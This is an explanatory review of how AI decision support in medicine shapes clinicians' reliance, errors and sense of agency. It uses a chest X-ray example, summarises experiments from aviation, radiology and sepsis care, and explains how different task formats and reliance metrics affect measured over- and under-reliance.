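# How AI decision support affects clinicians' agency, reliance and errors

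## What AI decision support is and how it can change a clinician's judgement

Decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The advice may be a suspected diagnosis, a mark on an image, an estimate of risk or a proposed treatment. Simple forms familiar in hospitals include electrocardiographs that print an interpretation of the trace and record systems that warn of dangerous drug combinations. Newer systems learn from large collections of cases labelled by experts. Some are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can discuss a whole case in ordinary prose. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on the same arrangement in fields from criminal justice to finance, where an AI provides a prediction or recommendation and a person chooses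 whether to follow it.

Most medical instruments supply data for the clinician to interpret. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI decision support instead supplies an interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly. A clinician who uses an accurate model will therefore not necessarily be accurate. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, the language model GPT-4 alone scored well above physicians, but physicians with access to it scored about the same as those without it.

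### A chest X-ray read beside an AI

Suppose an emergency doctor opens the chest X-ray of a 60-year-old man who smokes and has been short of breath since the morning. AI software has already drawn a box over the lower right lung, labelled "possible consolidation", meaning that fluid or pus may fill part of the lung, as in pneumonia. It has marked nothing else. The doctor has to report what the X-ray shows and decide what to do next, and she is accountable for both.

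Reliance is the extent to which the software's output changes or determines a clinician's final decision, regardless of how she feels about the software. If she first thought a patient's lung was clear, then noticed a box the software had drawn on the image, looked again and reported pneumonia, she relied on the advice. Whether that was good depends on whether the box was right. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, as when the box marks a harmless overlap of shadows and she prescribes antibiotics anyway. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the lung is infected but she dismisses the box as an artefact and sends the patient home. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which requires her to tell which she has been given in each case.

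The unmarked parts of the film matter as well, because a doctor can take the absence of a box as advice that nothing is there. Researchers accordingly separate two kinds of error. An error of commission is a wrong action that a person takes because the system advised it, such as the needless antibiotics. An error of omission is a failure to act or notice because the system gave no prompt. Suppose the man also has a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, at the top of the left side. The software has not marked it, and the doctor, who would have seen it on her own, does not see it now. (Some of the older literature uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and keeps "reliance" for doing nothing when no alarm sounds.)

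### Where the advice enters

The most similar well-studied case is breast screening with computer-aided detection, in which software places prompts on a mammogram and a specialist reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) drew on their own research into such a tool to explain how prompts can lead readers to miss cancers. Much of what they describe also applies to the chest film.

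AI advice can affect how a clinician searches an image. Readers learn, correctly, that areas without a prompt seldom contain anything, so they search them less. False prompts can also do harm, even when the reader doesn't trust the tool, because ruling out each one leaves less time for the rest of the image. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they read the same films unaided.

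Next the doctor forms hypotheses, and the danger is anchoring, in which a first value or answer pulls later judgement towards it. After reading "consolidation", she may attribute the breathlessness to pneumonia and give little thought to heart failure or a clot in the lung. Her own first impression can also be the anchor. If it was heart failure, she may dismiss the box even when it is correct. The researchers who ran the GPT-4 trial suggested that something like this might partly explain why physicians gained so little from the model, but they did not test it.

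She then looks for evidence, which might mean comparing the film with last year's, listening to the chest again or ordering a blood test. Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace looking for and weighing evidence, as when she skips the old film because the box seems to make it unnecessary. The bias is a habit of working and over-reliance is one of its results, so a doctor with a strong automation bias will still be right whenever the software is.

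Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that prompts affect decisions to recall women in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some readers may give the prompts more weight than the designers intended. They might reverse a decision to recall a woman because they see no prompt, which the screening procedure forbade. Other readers may become stricter about whom they recall without breaking any rule. Where they would once have recalled a woman for a moderately suspicious feature, they now wait to see whether the software marks it. This can be sensible, because a screening programme can handle only so many recalls, and a reader whose prompts lead to extra ones has reason to be stricter elsewhere. But stricter readers may also miss some cancers that they would have caught without the software.

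Finally, the doctor answers for her decision. She knows from the start that she will, and this can affect how carefully she takes the earlier steps.

### The cockpit experiments and what followed

Most of this vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from aviation. Mosier and three colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in 1998 after watching professional pilots make both kinds of error in simulated flights. It remained unclear whether the automation caused the errors or whether people just overlook things on long monitoring tasks.

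*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students, none of them pilots, performed a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

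In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a correct instrument was on the screen. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. A clinical tool's average effect can likewise hide errors that hardly occur without the tool. Alberdi and colleagues found much the same pattern in mammography, where the prompts reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others. Skitka's effect sizes do not transfer to hospitals, since students pressing buttons had little at stake and the aid erred on 12 events in 100.

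In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the opposite failure, neglecting useful automation, "disuse". They observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that such alarms often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is. In the X-ray example, suppose that 10 films in 1,000 show a pneumothorax, and that the software marks nine of those 10 but also 5% of the other 990. It will produce nine true flags and about 50 false ones. A doctor who learns that five flags in six are wrong will start to ignore them, including the nine that are right. Sánchez cites a real system with an even higher share of false alerts, a sepsis warning model used in hundreds of American hospitals. An outside evaluation found that about 88% of its alerts were false.

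As a remedy, Lee and See proposed in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust should match what the system can do, a match they call "calibration". They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because a doctor may trust the software and have no time to open it, or distrust it and follow it under pressure. Trust can also be more or less specific. If the X-ray software is good at detecting pneumothorax and poor at detecting small nodules, a single overall level of trust will be wrong for one or the other, even if it suits the software's average performance.

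### Why people defer

Saving effort is the most obvious explanation. A tool saves no work if every output needs a full check, and one general practitioner interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) said that double-checking would "do away with the value of it". Skitka's later studies fit this explanation. Seventy students imagined a cockpit in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed a fire in the other, and they knew how reliable each source was. When they could see both sources, they showed no preference for the computer and generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people who make errors of commission mostly fail to look at the other evidence, rather than seeing it and discounting it. The flight experiment fits this explanation less well, because students with the aid tracked the target no better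 than those without it and found the task just as hard.

How hard AI advice is to check depends on its form. Sánchez suggests that a box on an image is easy to verify because the doctor only has to look inside it, whereas verifying a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this directly, but it would explain why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis.

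Deference can also be reasonable. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department treating a patient with chest pain. A system that she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist gives one diagnosis a probability of 76%, a second 13%, and all others together 11%. She treats for the most likely diagnosis, but the patient has one of the rare ones. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system might have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. If the percentages are accurate, following the top suggestion will be right about three times in four, and the remaining cases will look like over-reliance only in hindsight. Physicians also defer to human experts. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount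 whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Reasonable trust does not fully explain reliance on the aid, though. Skitka's students thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time (it was actually right 94% of the time), and they knew that the gauges were never wrong. Given those beliefs, they had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted a gauge, and their only reason for not looking at the gauge was convenience.

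Another explanation is that users feel less responsible for a task when they share it with software. People often put in less effort when they share a task with others, and a user may treat the software as another member of the team. Among the students in Skitka's study, those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for errors of commission. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters made pilots accountable, performance did not significantly change. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case imposing accountability would do little.

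All of these explanations may apply at once to a tired doctor with a good tool, but they call for different remedies: making checks easier, giving better information about when the tool fails, or dividing responsibility differently. Alberdi and colleagues therefore object to "complacency" as a catch-all term. The term implies that the user is at fault, and in their mammography research, readers who said they mistrusted the tool also made these errors.

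### Feeling in charge

Sense of agency is the feeling of making a decision oneself and being in control of it, and this feeling can be mistaken.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives the usual, broader definition, a feeling of control over actions and their consequences. Most experiments have accordingly studied simple movements, such as pressing a key to produce a tone. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) argues for treating the decision as a separate level, at which people feel that they originate a choice and commit to it, even if no movement follows. This is the relevant level for the doctor, who may know that she typed the report but not feel that "pneumonia" was her own conclusion.

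A clinician who looks where the software points and sees a shadow there can feel that the finding is her own, even when she has merely copied the software's box. When the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, which suggests how such a conviction might form. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice, underestimated its influence and believed they had decided for themselves.

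In an experiment with assistive robots, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people performed better when the robot did more of the work, but felt less in control. A doctor may likewise reach the right diagnosis with the software's help but feel overruled. One general practitioner in the 2025 interviews dreaded becoming "a servant of an AI". That fear is about who makes the decisions, so it would remain even if the AI were always right. Clinicians may also dislike AI advice without relying on it any less. In an experiment cited by *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

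People's sense of how much they contribute to a decision can match their actual contribution. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had people sort signals into two classes with the help of systems of varying quality. They measured each person's contribution by how unpredictable the final choices remained given the system's output, and compared this with a theoretical optimum and with the person's own estimate. The theoretical values correlated strongly with both the measured contributions and people's estimates. However, people who were poor at the task and had a much better system used it too little, and so contributed more to the outcome than was optimal. The equivalent in the emergency department is a clinician who is weak at reading X-rays and overrules a strong tool, which makes her decisions less accurate even though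 she contributes more to them.

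## Choosing the form of the question the clinician answers

A designer can ask the emergency doctor different kinds of questions about the man's chest X-ray. In a binary task, she chooses between two answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. In a multi-class task, she chooses the one right answer from three or more, such as which of five conditions best explains his breathlessness. In a multi-label task, she judges whether each of several listed findings is present, and any number of them may be. These are all constrained tasks, meaning that she must answer from a fixed list, which the AI may shorten (discussed in a later section). In an open-ended task, she writes the report in her own words, perhaps starting from an AI draft.

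The form determines which mistakes she can make, and how much she gains by noticing that the AI has made one.

| Form | Example | What the doctor knows once she sees that the AI is wrong | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Is there a pneumothorax? | The right answer | A miss or a false alarm |
| Multi-class | Which of these five conditions explains the breathlessness? | The answer is one of the other four | Any of four wrong answers |
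| Multi-label | Which of these 14 findings does the film show? | The right answer for that finding, and nothing about the other 13 | Misses, false alarms, or both on one film |
| Open-ended | Write the report | This statement needs changing | All of the above, plus wrong location, severity or emphasis, and silence about things no list mentions |

### Two answers or several

In a binary task, a doctor who can tell when the software is wrong needs no further skill to answer correctly, because rejecting "pneumothorax" means answering "no pneumothorax". But if she believes a false flag, she gives a false alarm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who rated 20 brain scans for a suspected aneurysm, with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable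 without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

A doctor who rejects wrong AI advice on a question with two options is left with the right answer, but with five options she must still choose among the other four, and a guess would be right only a quarter of the time. Success at rejecting wrong binary advice is therefore weak evidence about tasks with more options, such as the skin-lesion diagnoses in experiments described in a later section.

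When a question has more than two possible answers, the doctor and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a doctor first thinks of heart failure, the AI suggests pneumonia, and she sticks with heart failure, but the patient has a clot in the lung. The scoring schemes that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* record her first answer, the advice and her final answer only as right or wrong. All three are wrong, so the scheme they call traditional would count this as over-reliance, even though she ignored the advice. That label makes some sense in a binary task, where two wrong answers must be the same.

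Longer lists carry a further risk, even for careful clinicians. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a perfectly rational person who sees AI advice, decides how much effort to put into gathering more evidence, and then acts. The paper judges only the quality of the final action. It proves that AI advice never lowers that quality on average when the truth has just two possible states, but can when it has three.

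In one example, a patient has a 10% chance of a severe condition, a 30% chance of a mild one, and a 60% chance of one in which treatment does harm. Treatment is worth 3 points in the first case, 1 in the second and −3 in the third, and withholding it is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor runs tests first, and her decisions are worth 0.364 points on average. With an AI that identifies the severe condition perfectly, she treats the patients it flags. For the others, the chance that treatment would do harm rises to two in three, further tests are no longer worth her effort, and she sends them home. Her decisions are then worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 points on average, about 18% less than before, because she no longer treats any of the mild cases. By her own reckoning she is still better off, because she saves the effort of testing.

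An AI that never errs can make a rational doctor's decisions worse. Chen and colleagues chose their numbers to prove that this is possible, and their model does not estimate how often it happens. The reassuring result for binary tasks is also limited. It concerns the average over all cases, so false flags can still mislead readers on particular scans, and it assumes that people weigh the advice correctly.

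When the task is to name the right category, the harm in Chen and colleagues' model can occur only if there are at least four categories of unequal importance (under a standard measure of the cost of information). In their example, a triage list has three urgent categories and one routine one. If advice makes "routine" look more likely, the user puts less attention into telling the urgent categories apart, and the value of the decisions falls by about 0.6%. The loss is small, but it suggests that a designer who adds a low-stakes option to a list of urgent ones should check what happens to accuracy on the urgent ones.

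### Fourteen findings on one film

Suppose a form lists 14 findings, the software is right 95% of the time on each, and its errors are independent. The chance that all 14 labels on a film are right is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. A doctor who accepts whole reports therefore passes on at least one error in about half of her films, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. To get every label right on nine films in ten, the software would need to be about 99.25% accurate on each finding.

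Errors are unlikely to be independent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CentaurMD* that diseases occur together and that readers who miss one finding tend to report particular others in its place. If all the software's errors fell on the same few difficult films, it could read up to 95% of films without error. If no film had more than one error, it would read only 30% without error. The 49% figure lies between these extremes and is best used as a warning that small error rates on individual findings can add up to errors on many films.

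Accuracy on each finding can mislead by itself. If one film in 100 shows a pneumothorax, software that never marks one is 99% accurate on that finding. A buyer needs to know what share of real cases the software detects for each finding.

Human reports have errors too, so it would be unwise to accept whole reports unread, whoever wrote them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers evaluated preliminary chest X-ray reports. They accepted 70.5% of the reports written by AI alone and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. They judged that findings were missing from 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports.

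A multi-label form lets the doctor accept some of the AI's findings and reject others, for example by keeping "consolidation" and deleting "nodule". Zhang and colleagues use this separation to weight the doctor's and the AI's answers differently for each finding, since the doctor may be better at one and the AI at another. Their method cut the share of wrong labels by 39% on average compared with other ways of merging the two. But an algorithm combined the answers afterwards, and no clinician saw any advice. The result therefore shows how much there is to gain from choosing well between the two on each finding, but not whether clinicians can do so.

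In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, two junior radiologists were selective about which of the AI's findings they accepted. Across all films, the AI marked 730 findings and a senior radiologist marked 600. With the AI, one junior's total rose from 406 to 449 and the other's from 452 to 502. Both reported more nodules and fibrosis, but the same number of enlarged hearts. They ignored most of what the AI added. They were surely right to ignore some of it, since the AI marked nearly twice as many nodules as the senior radiologist, but their totals were still well below the senior's. We can't tell from these totals which marks on which films were correct, so we can't separate sensible rejection from under-reliance.

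### Findings outside the list

A list directs the reader to what is on it and implies that she can skip the rest. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment without AI in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not notice it.

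No published study appears to have had clinicians both answer a binary question and fill in a multi-label form for the same cases with the same AI, so it is unknown how errors, reliance or the sense of agency differ between the two. The closest study, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), compared free text with a multi-label form. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students read 35 chest X-rays from intensive care in three ways. First they typed free text. At least two weeks later, they used a form to rate the severity of eight items, such as fluid around each lung. Finally, they used the same form with the AI's answers already entered, which they could change. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

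The empty form saved time but did not make readers more accurate. Average reading time fell from 88 seconds with free text to 37 with the empty form and 25 with the form prefilled by the AI. Agreement with a panel of six experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.58 for free text, 0.60 for the empty form and 0.71 for the prefilled one. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers overruled some of its correct answers. Khoobi and colleagues had told them that the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

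With either version of the form, readers tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs, which the form did not cover. It also had no entry for pneumothorax. Such a form could therefore make a small pneumothorax, like the one in the earlier example, easier to miss, and the accuracy scores would not have included the miss because they covered only the listed items. The empty form also started with every item set to "none" or "normal", so a reader who overlooked a listed finding recorded it as absent without deciding that it was.

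All participants in the experiment used the three methods in the same order on the same films, so practice may explain some of the improvement. No one combined AI advice with free text, so the results cannot show whether the advice works differently in a form than in free text.

### More than 400,000 possible labels

Researchers can measure omissions more directly if they know everything a reader should have marked. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) did this with hospital notes in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Their 18 participants, four medical graduates and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students, had to highlight every phrase that named a clinical concept and link it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a medical vocabulary. In the note "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC", for example, they had to recognise "carbo" as the chemotherapy drug carboplatin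 and "ia" as delivery into an artery. The task combines a multi-label problem, deciding which concepts are present, with a very large multi-class one, choosing the right entry for each.

In the first stage, the software offered some participants ten possible labels for each phrase they highlighted. For one group, Levy and colleagues weakened the software by removing the right label for a quarter of the less obvious phrases. Participants were good at noticing when the list was inadequate. They searched beyond it only 17% of the time when it contained the right label, but more than 80% of the time when it didn't.

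Clinicians did worse when the software lacked a label that they expected it to know. For phrases whose label the researchers had removed, the group using the weakened software searched 73% of the time and got 53% of the phrases fully right, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some concluded that no matching entry existed, while others chose a close but inexact one, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. Their expectations of the software were generally accurate, but led them to make mistakes when a label was missing.

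In the second stage, the software marked and labelled about three-quarters of the phrases in advance, and 85% of its labels were correct. Participants could accept a suggestion with one click. They accepted more than 99% of the fully correct ones, but the median participant also accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. Ten people accepted the label "persistence" for a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines the term as mental perseverance. Individuals accepted between 8% and 58% of the wrong labels, and their accuracy in the first stage did not predict who would accept more. Flags showing the software's confidence made no noticeable difference.

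Levy and colleagues looked at the phrases the software had left unmarked and measured initiative as the share that participants marked themselves. The median was 58% for people who received suggestions and 74% for people who did not. The group without suggestions had only three people, so comparing each participant with their own first stage is more convincing. People who now had suggestions marked 12% fewer of the same kinds of phrase on average than in their first stage, while people without them marked 4% more. The drop was largest for compound terms such as "RV thrombus".

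The participants were unaware of this. All of those with suggestions said that the pre-marked phrases made it easier to label the rest, and one whose share had dropped from 63% to 37% reported double-checking for gaps. Levy and colleagues call the effect a loss of agency, but they measured behaviour, an increase in errors of omission. This is distinct from the sense of agency, which seems if anything to have held up. Participants with suggestions still found slightly more phrases in total, because the software's marks more than made up for the ones they missed. In Skitka's flight experiment, average performance also improved even though participants made new errors of omission.

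Mistakes in this task carried no penalty and put no patient at risk, and Levy and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to a binary question. They add that even a binary question about an image contains smaller ones, such as whether a given patch looks like cancer, and software that directs attention to some patches could reduce doctors' initiative in examining the others. A multi-label form might counter this by making the doctor enter "absent" for every unflagged finding, so that ruling one out would require a decision. None of these experiments tested such a form, and it would take extra time on every normal film.

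### Reports in the doctor's own words

Free text lets a doctor mention things that no list anticipates, but it makes errors hard to define. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-read films from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with their original reports. In up to 43.8% of the cases where at least one of them thought an enlarged heart was definitely or probably present, the original report did not mention it. Some of these omissions must reflect disagreement over borderline hearts, since one radiologist's "probably" was enough to count a case. But when a report omits an enlarged heart, a reader cannot tell whether the doctor who wrote it missed the enlargement, thought it trivial or assumed that everyone already knew.

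Experts also disagree about what counts as an omission. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a case in which three radiologists reviewed another radiologist's report of a pneumothorax. One found a critical omission, a possible tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest. The other two made no changes to the report.

An open-ended task also changes what kind of advice is useful. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who received the AI's full written reasoning took about 2.5 minutes to write a report on an abnormal film, compared with 5.5 minutes without it. They observed that if they had received only a label such as "pneumothorax", they would still have had to re-read the film to locate and describe the finding. A correct answer to a binary question would therefore have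 left them with most of the work.

### Whether accept-or-reject experiments misrepresent clinical work

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticizes experiments in which a clinician accepts or rejects an AI's output on exactly the task the AI performs. Clinicians often follow only part of the advice. A wrong diagnosis may also prompt a test that helps the patient, but an experiment that stops at the diagnosis counts it only as harm. In a hospital, the AI may have a different role, such as alerting the doctor after the order has been placed. It may also help clinicians explain a choice to a patient or colleague.

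*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper that argues from earlier studies and presents no new data. It recommends building measures of reliance into more realistic tasks, such as having radiologists give their diagnosis as free text, rather than abandoning those measures. Related work supports the idea that clinicians want more than answers. One intensive-care clinician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) hoped for AI that would interrupt habitual thinking and prompt a pause. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats every decision as a choice between the human's recommendation and the AI's, but acknowledges that this does not suit every real case. When estimating a quantity, for example, people may settle on a third value.

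The case for constrained tasks is that without them nobody can say what an error is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make it in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. To call a decision flawed, they argue, an experimenter must specify the possible truths, the available answers and the score for each combination, and must give participants enough information to work out the best answer. Suppose that missing a pneumothorax is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor should then report one whenever she puts its probability above 10%, because at that point 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If she reports one at 20% and the lung turns out to be intact, her answer was wrong but her decision was right. An experimenter who never told her how much worse a miss is cannot fault her either way. (Asking for the probability itself avoids some of this difficulty, as in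 an experiment on radiologists' beliefs that a later section covers.)

Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in AI-assisted decisions, Hullman and colleagues judged that only 10 gave participants enough information to support the claim. Even simple tasks often fail this standard, and a free-text diagnosis would make it harder to meet. The standard requires a finite list of mutually exclusive possible truths, but the list can have more than two entries. Fourteen yes-or-no findings make such a list, with 2¹⁴ or 16,384 combinations. However, no one could explain to a participant how likely each combination is, and Hullman and colleagues accept that multi-label experiments may have to convey these probabilities roughly, through a sample of solved cases.

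A recent experiment shows that a task can limit clinicians to fixed options and still capture partial reliance on AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already scored every option. The cases were deliberately difficult, and always following the AI's single recommended treatment would have produced an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI.

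Physicians who saw the recommendation chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it, and the increase was about as large for bad recommendations as for good ones. An accept-or-reject measure would have detected this over-reliance but missed differences among the apparent rejections. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it more often than they did unaided (38.8% compared with 25.5%, a difference that could be due to chance). They made this choice much less often when the advice was good. Under poor advice, these neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues infer that physicians reconsidered the case and adapted the advice.

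That reading is plausible but indirect, because the physicians did not record an answer before seeing the advice. The benefit of adapting is more fairly judged by comparing 56.3% with the unaided physicians' 47.1% than with 31.8%, since unaided physicians already did much better than the AI. The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment could look for adaptation only because its list was long enough for a physician to choose something close to the advice without following it exactly. If the question had been whether to give the recommended treatment, yes or no, every adapted plan would have counted as a "no".

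## Measuring reliance on the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues had to infer that physicians adapted poor sepsis advice, because the physicians had not recorded a plan before seeing it. Most reliance experiments avoid this problem by asking every question twice. A participant answers alone, sees advice that the experimenters know to be right or wrong, and then answers again. This procedure, the judge-advisor system, comes from research on how people take advice from each other.

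Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it with 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of 16 reviews, participants made their own classification, saw the AI's, and then classified the review again. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on eight of the 16. They gave no feedback during the main task, so participants could not find out how often the AI was wrong.

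### Eight possible patterns

Suppose the emergency doctor reads 100 chest films and says whether each shows a pneumothorax. After each answer she sees the AI's answer and gives a final one. The AI is right on 80 films. Her first answers are right on 70, of which the AI gets 58 right and 12 wrong. Of the 30 films she gets wrong, the AI gets 22 right and eight wrong. After seeing the AI's answers, she corrects 11 of the 22 errors on which the AI is right and switches to the wrong answer on four of the 12 films that only she had right. She keeps her first answer on all other films.

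| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Films | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | She and the AI agreed |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | She dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | Right advice corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | She rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | She rejected wrong advice |
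| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Wrong advice misled her (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | She and the AI made the same error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | She found the right answer against the AI and her own first view |

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician corrects, counting only cases where the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the clinician keeps, counting only cases where the advice is wrong.

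Relative AI reliance = 11 ÷ (11 + 11) = 50%

Relative self-reliance = 8 ÷ (8 + 4) = 67%

Neither ratio means much without the other. A doctor who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who ignores it scores the reverse. Together with the first answers, they account for her final accuracy:

Final accuracy = 70 + (22 × 50%) − (12 × 33%) = 70 + 11 − 4 = 77

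The advice helped her, but the pair did not achieve complementarity because the AI alone would have scored 80. If she still lost four right answers, she would have to correct 15 of her 22 errors to beat the AI. If she still corrected 11 errors, she would have to keep all 12 of her right answers. She would score 92 if she chose perfectly between her own answer and the AI's on every film.

How close the doctor could get to 92 depends on how well she can recognise the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn, from random ones, which nobody can detect. If all the AI's errors were random, she would do best to follow it every time, because on the 34 films where they disagree it is right 22 times and she is right 12 times. She would then score 80, and could score higher only by telling good advice from bad.

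*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares people's decisions in an experiment with those of a perfectly rational person facing the same task, and divides the loss into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to distinguish cases where it is right from cases where it is wrong. The distinction matters to designers because the remedies differ. A doctor who follows a good tool too rarely may only need to learn how accurate it is, whereas one who can't tell its good advice from its bad needs better information about each case.

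### Several percentages for the same harm

The four films on which wrong advice misled the doctor can appear in a study's results as any of these figures:

- 4% of all 100 films
- 12% of the 34 films on which she and the AI first disagreed
- 20% of the 20 films with wrong advice
- 33% of the 12 films on which wrong advice could do harm, because she had started with the right answer

All four are correct. The 4% is how often a hospital can expect this harm if its films, doctors and AI resemble those in the study. The 33% measures how easily the doctor gives up a right answer, and it is the complement of her relative self-reliance. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance with disagreements as the denominator (34 here), which is not obvious from the term.

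Other studies also count errors that the advice did not cause. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any final answer that matches wrong advice is over-reliance. The doctor's figure is then 12 films out of 20, or 60%, although she had already got eight of the 12 wrong by herself. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured over-reliance this way, as did about half of the reviewed experiments. A supplier could therefore quote 4% and a critic 60% from the same data. A buyer is safest asking for the counts in all eight rows.

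The under-reliance rate depends just as much on the denominator. The 11 errors that the doctor failed to correct are 11% of all films, 14% of the 80 with right advice and 50% of the 22 on which the advice could have helped. Researchers reported a figure labelled over-reliance in 13 of the 22 experiments, but one for under-reliance in only eight.

The labels can also mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three naming schemes. In one, based on the idea that technology dominates its users, a user who corrects an error by following correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". This report does not count that as over-reliance.

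Both relative measures leave out the films on which the doctor's first answer matched the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance cannot be inferred there, since she may have relied on the AI or simply held the same view. The measures therefore miss a possible harm on the eight films where both are wrong, because the AI's agreement may reassure her so that she doesn't repeat the film or ask a colleague. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, try to capture this effect by asking clinicians how confident they are before and after the advice. They count a rise in confidence as appropriate when both are right, and a fall as appropriate when both are wrong. This detects an effect that the answers alone would hide, but it depends on clinicians' ratings of their own certainty, which may change on a second look whatever the AI advised.

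### Why agreement is not reliance

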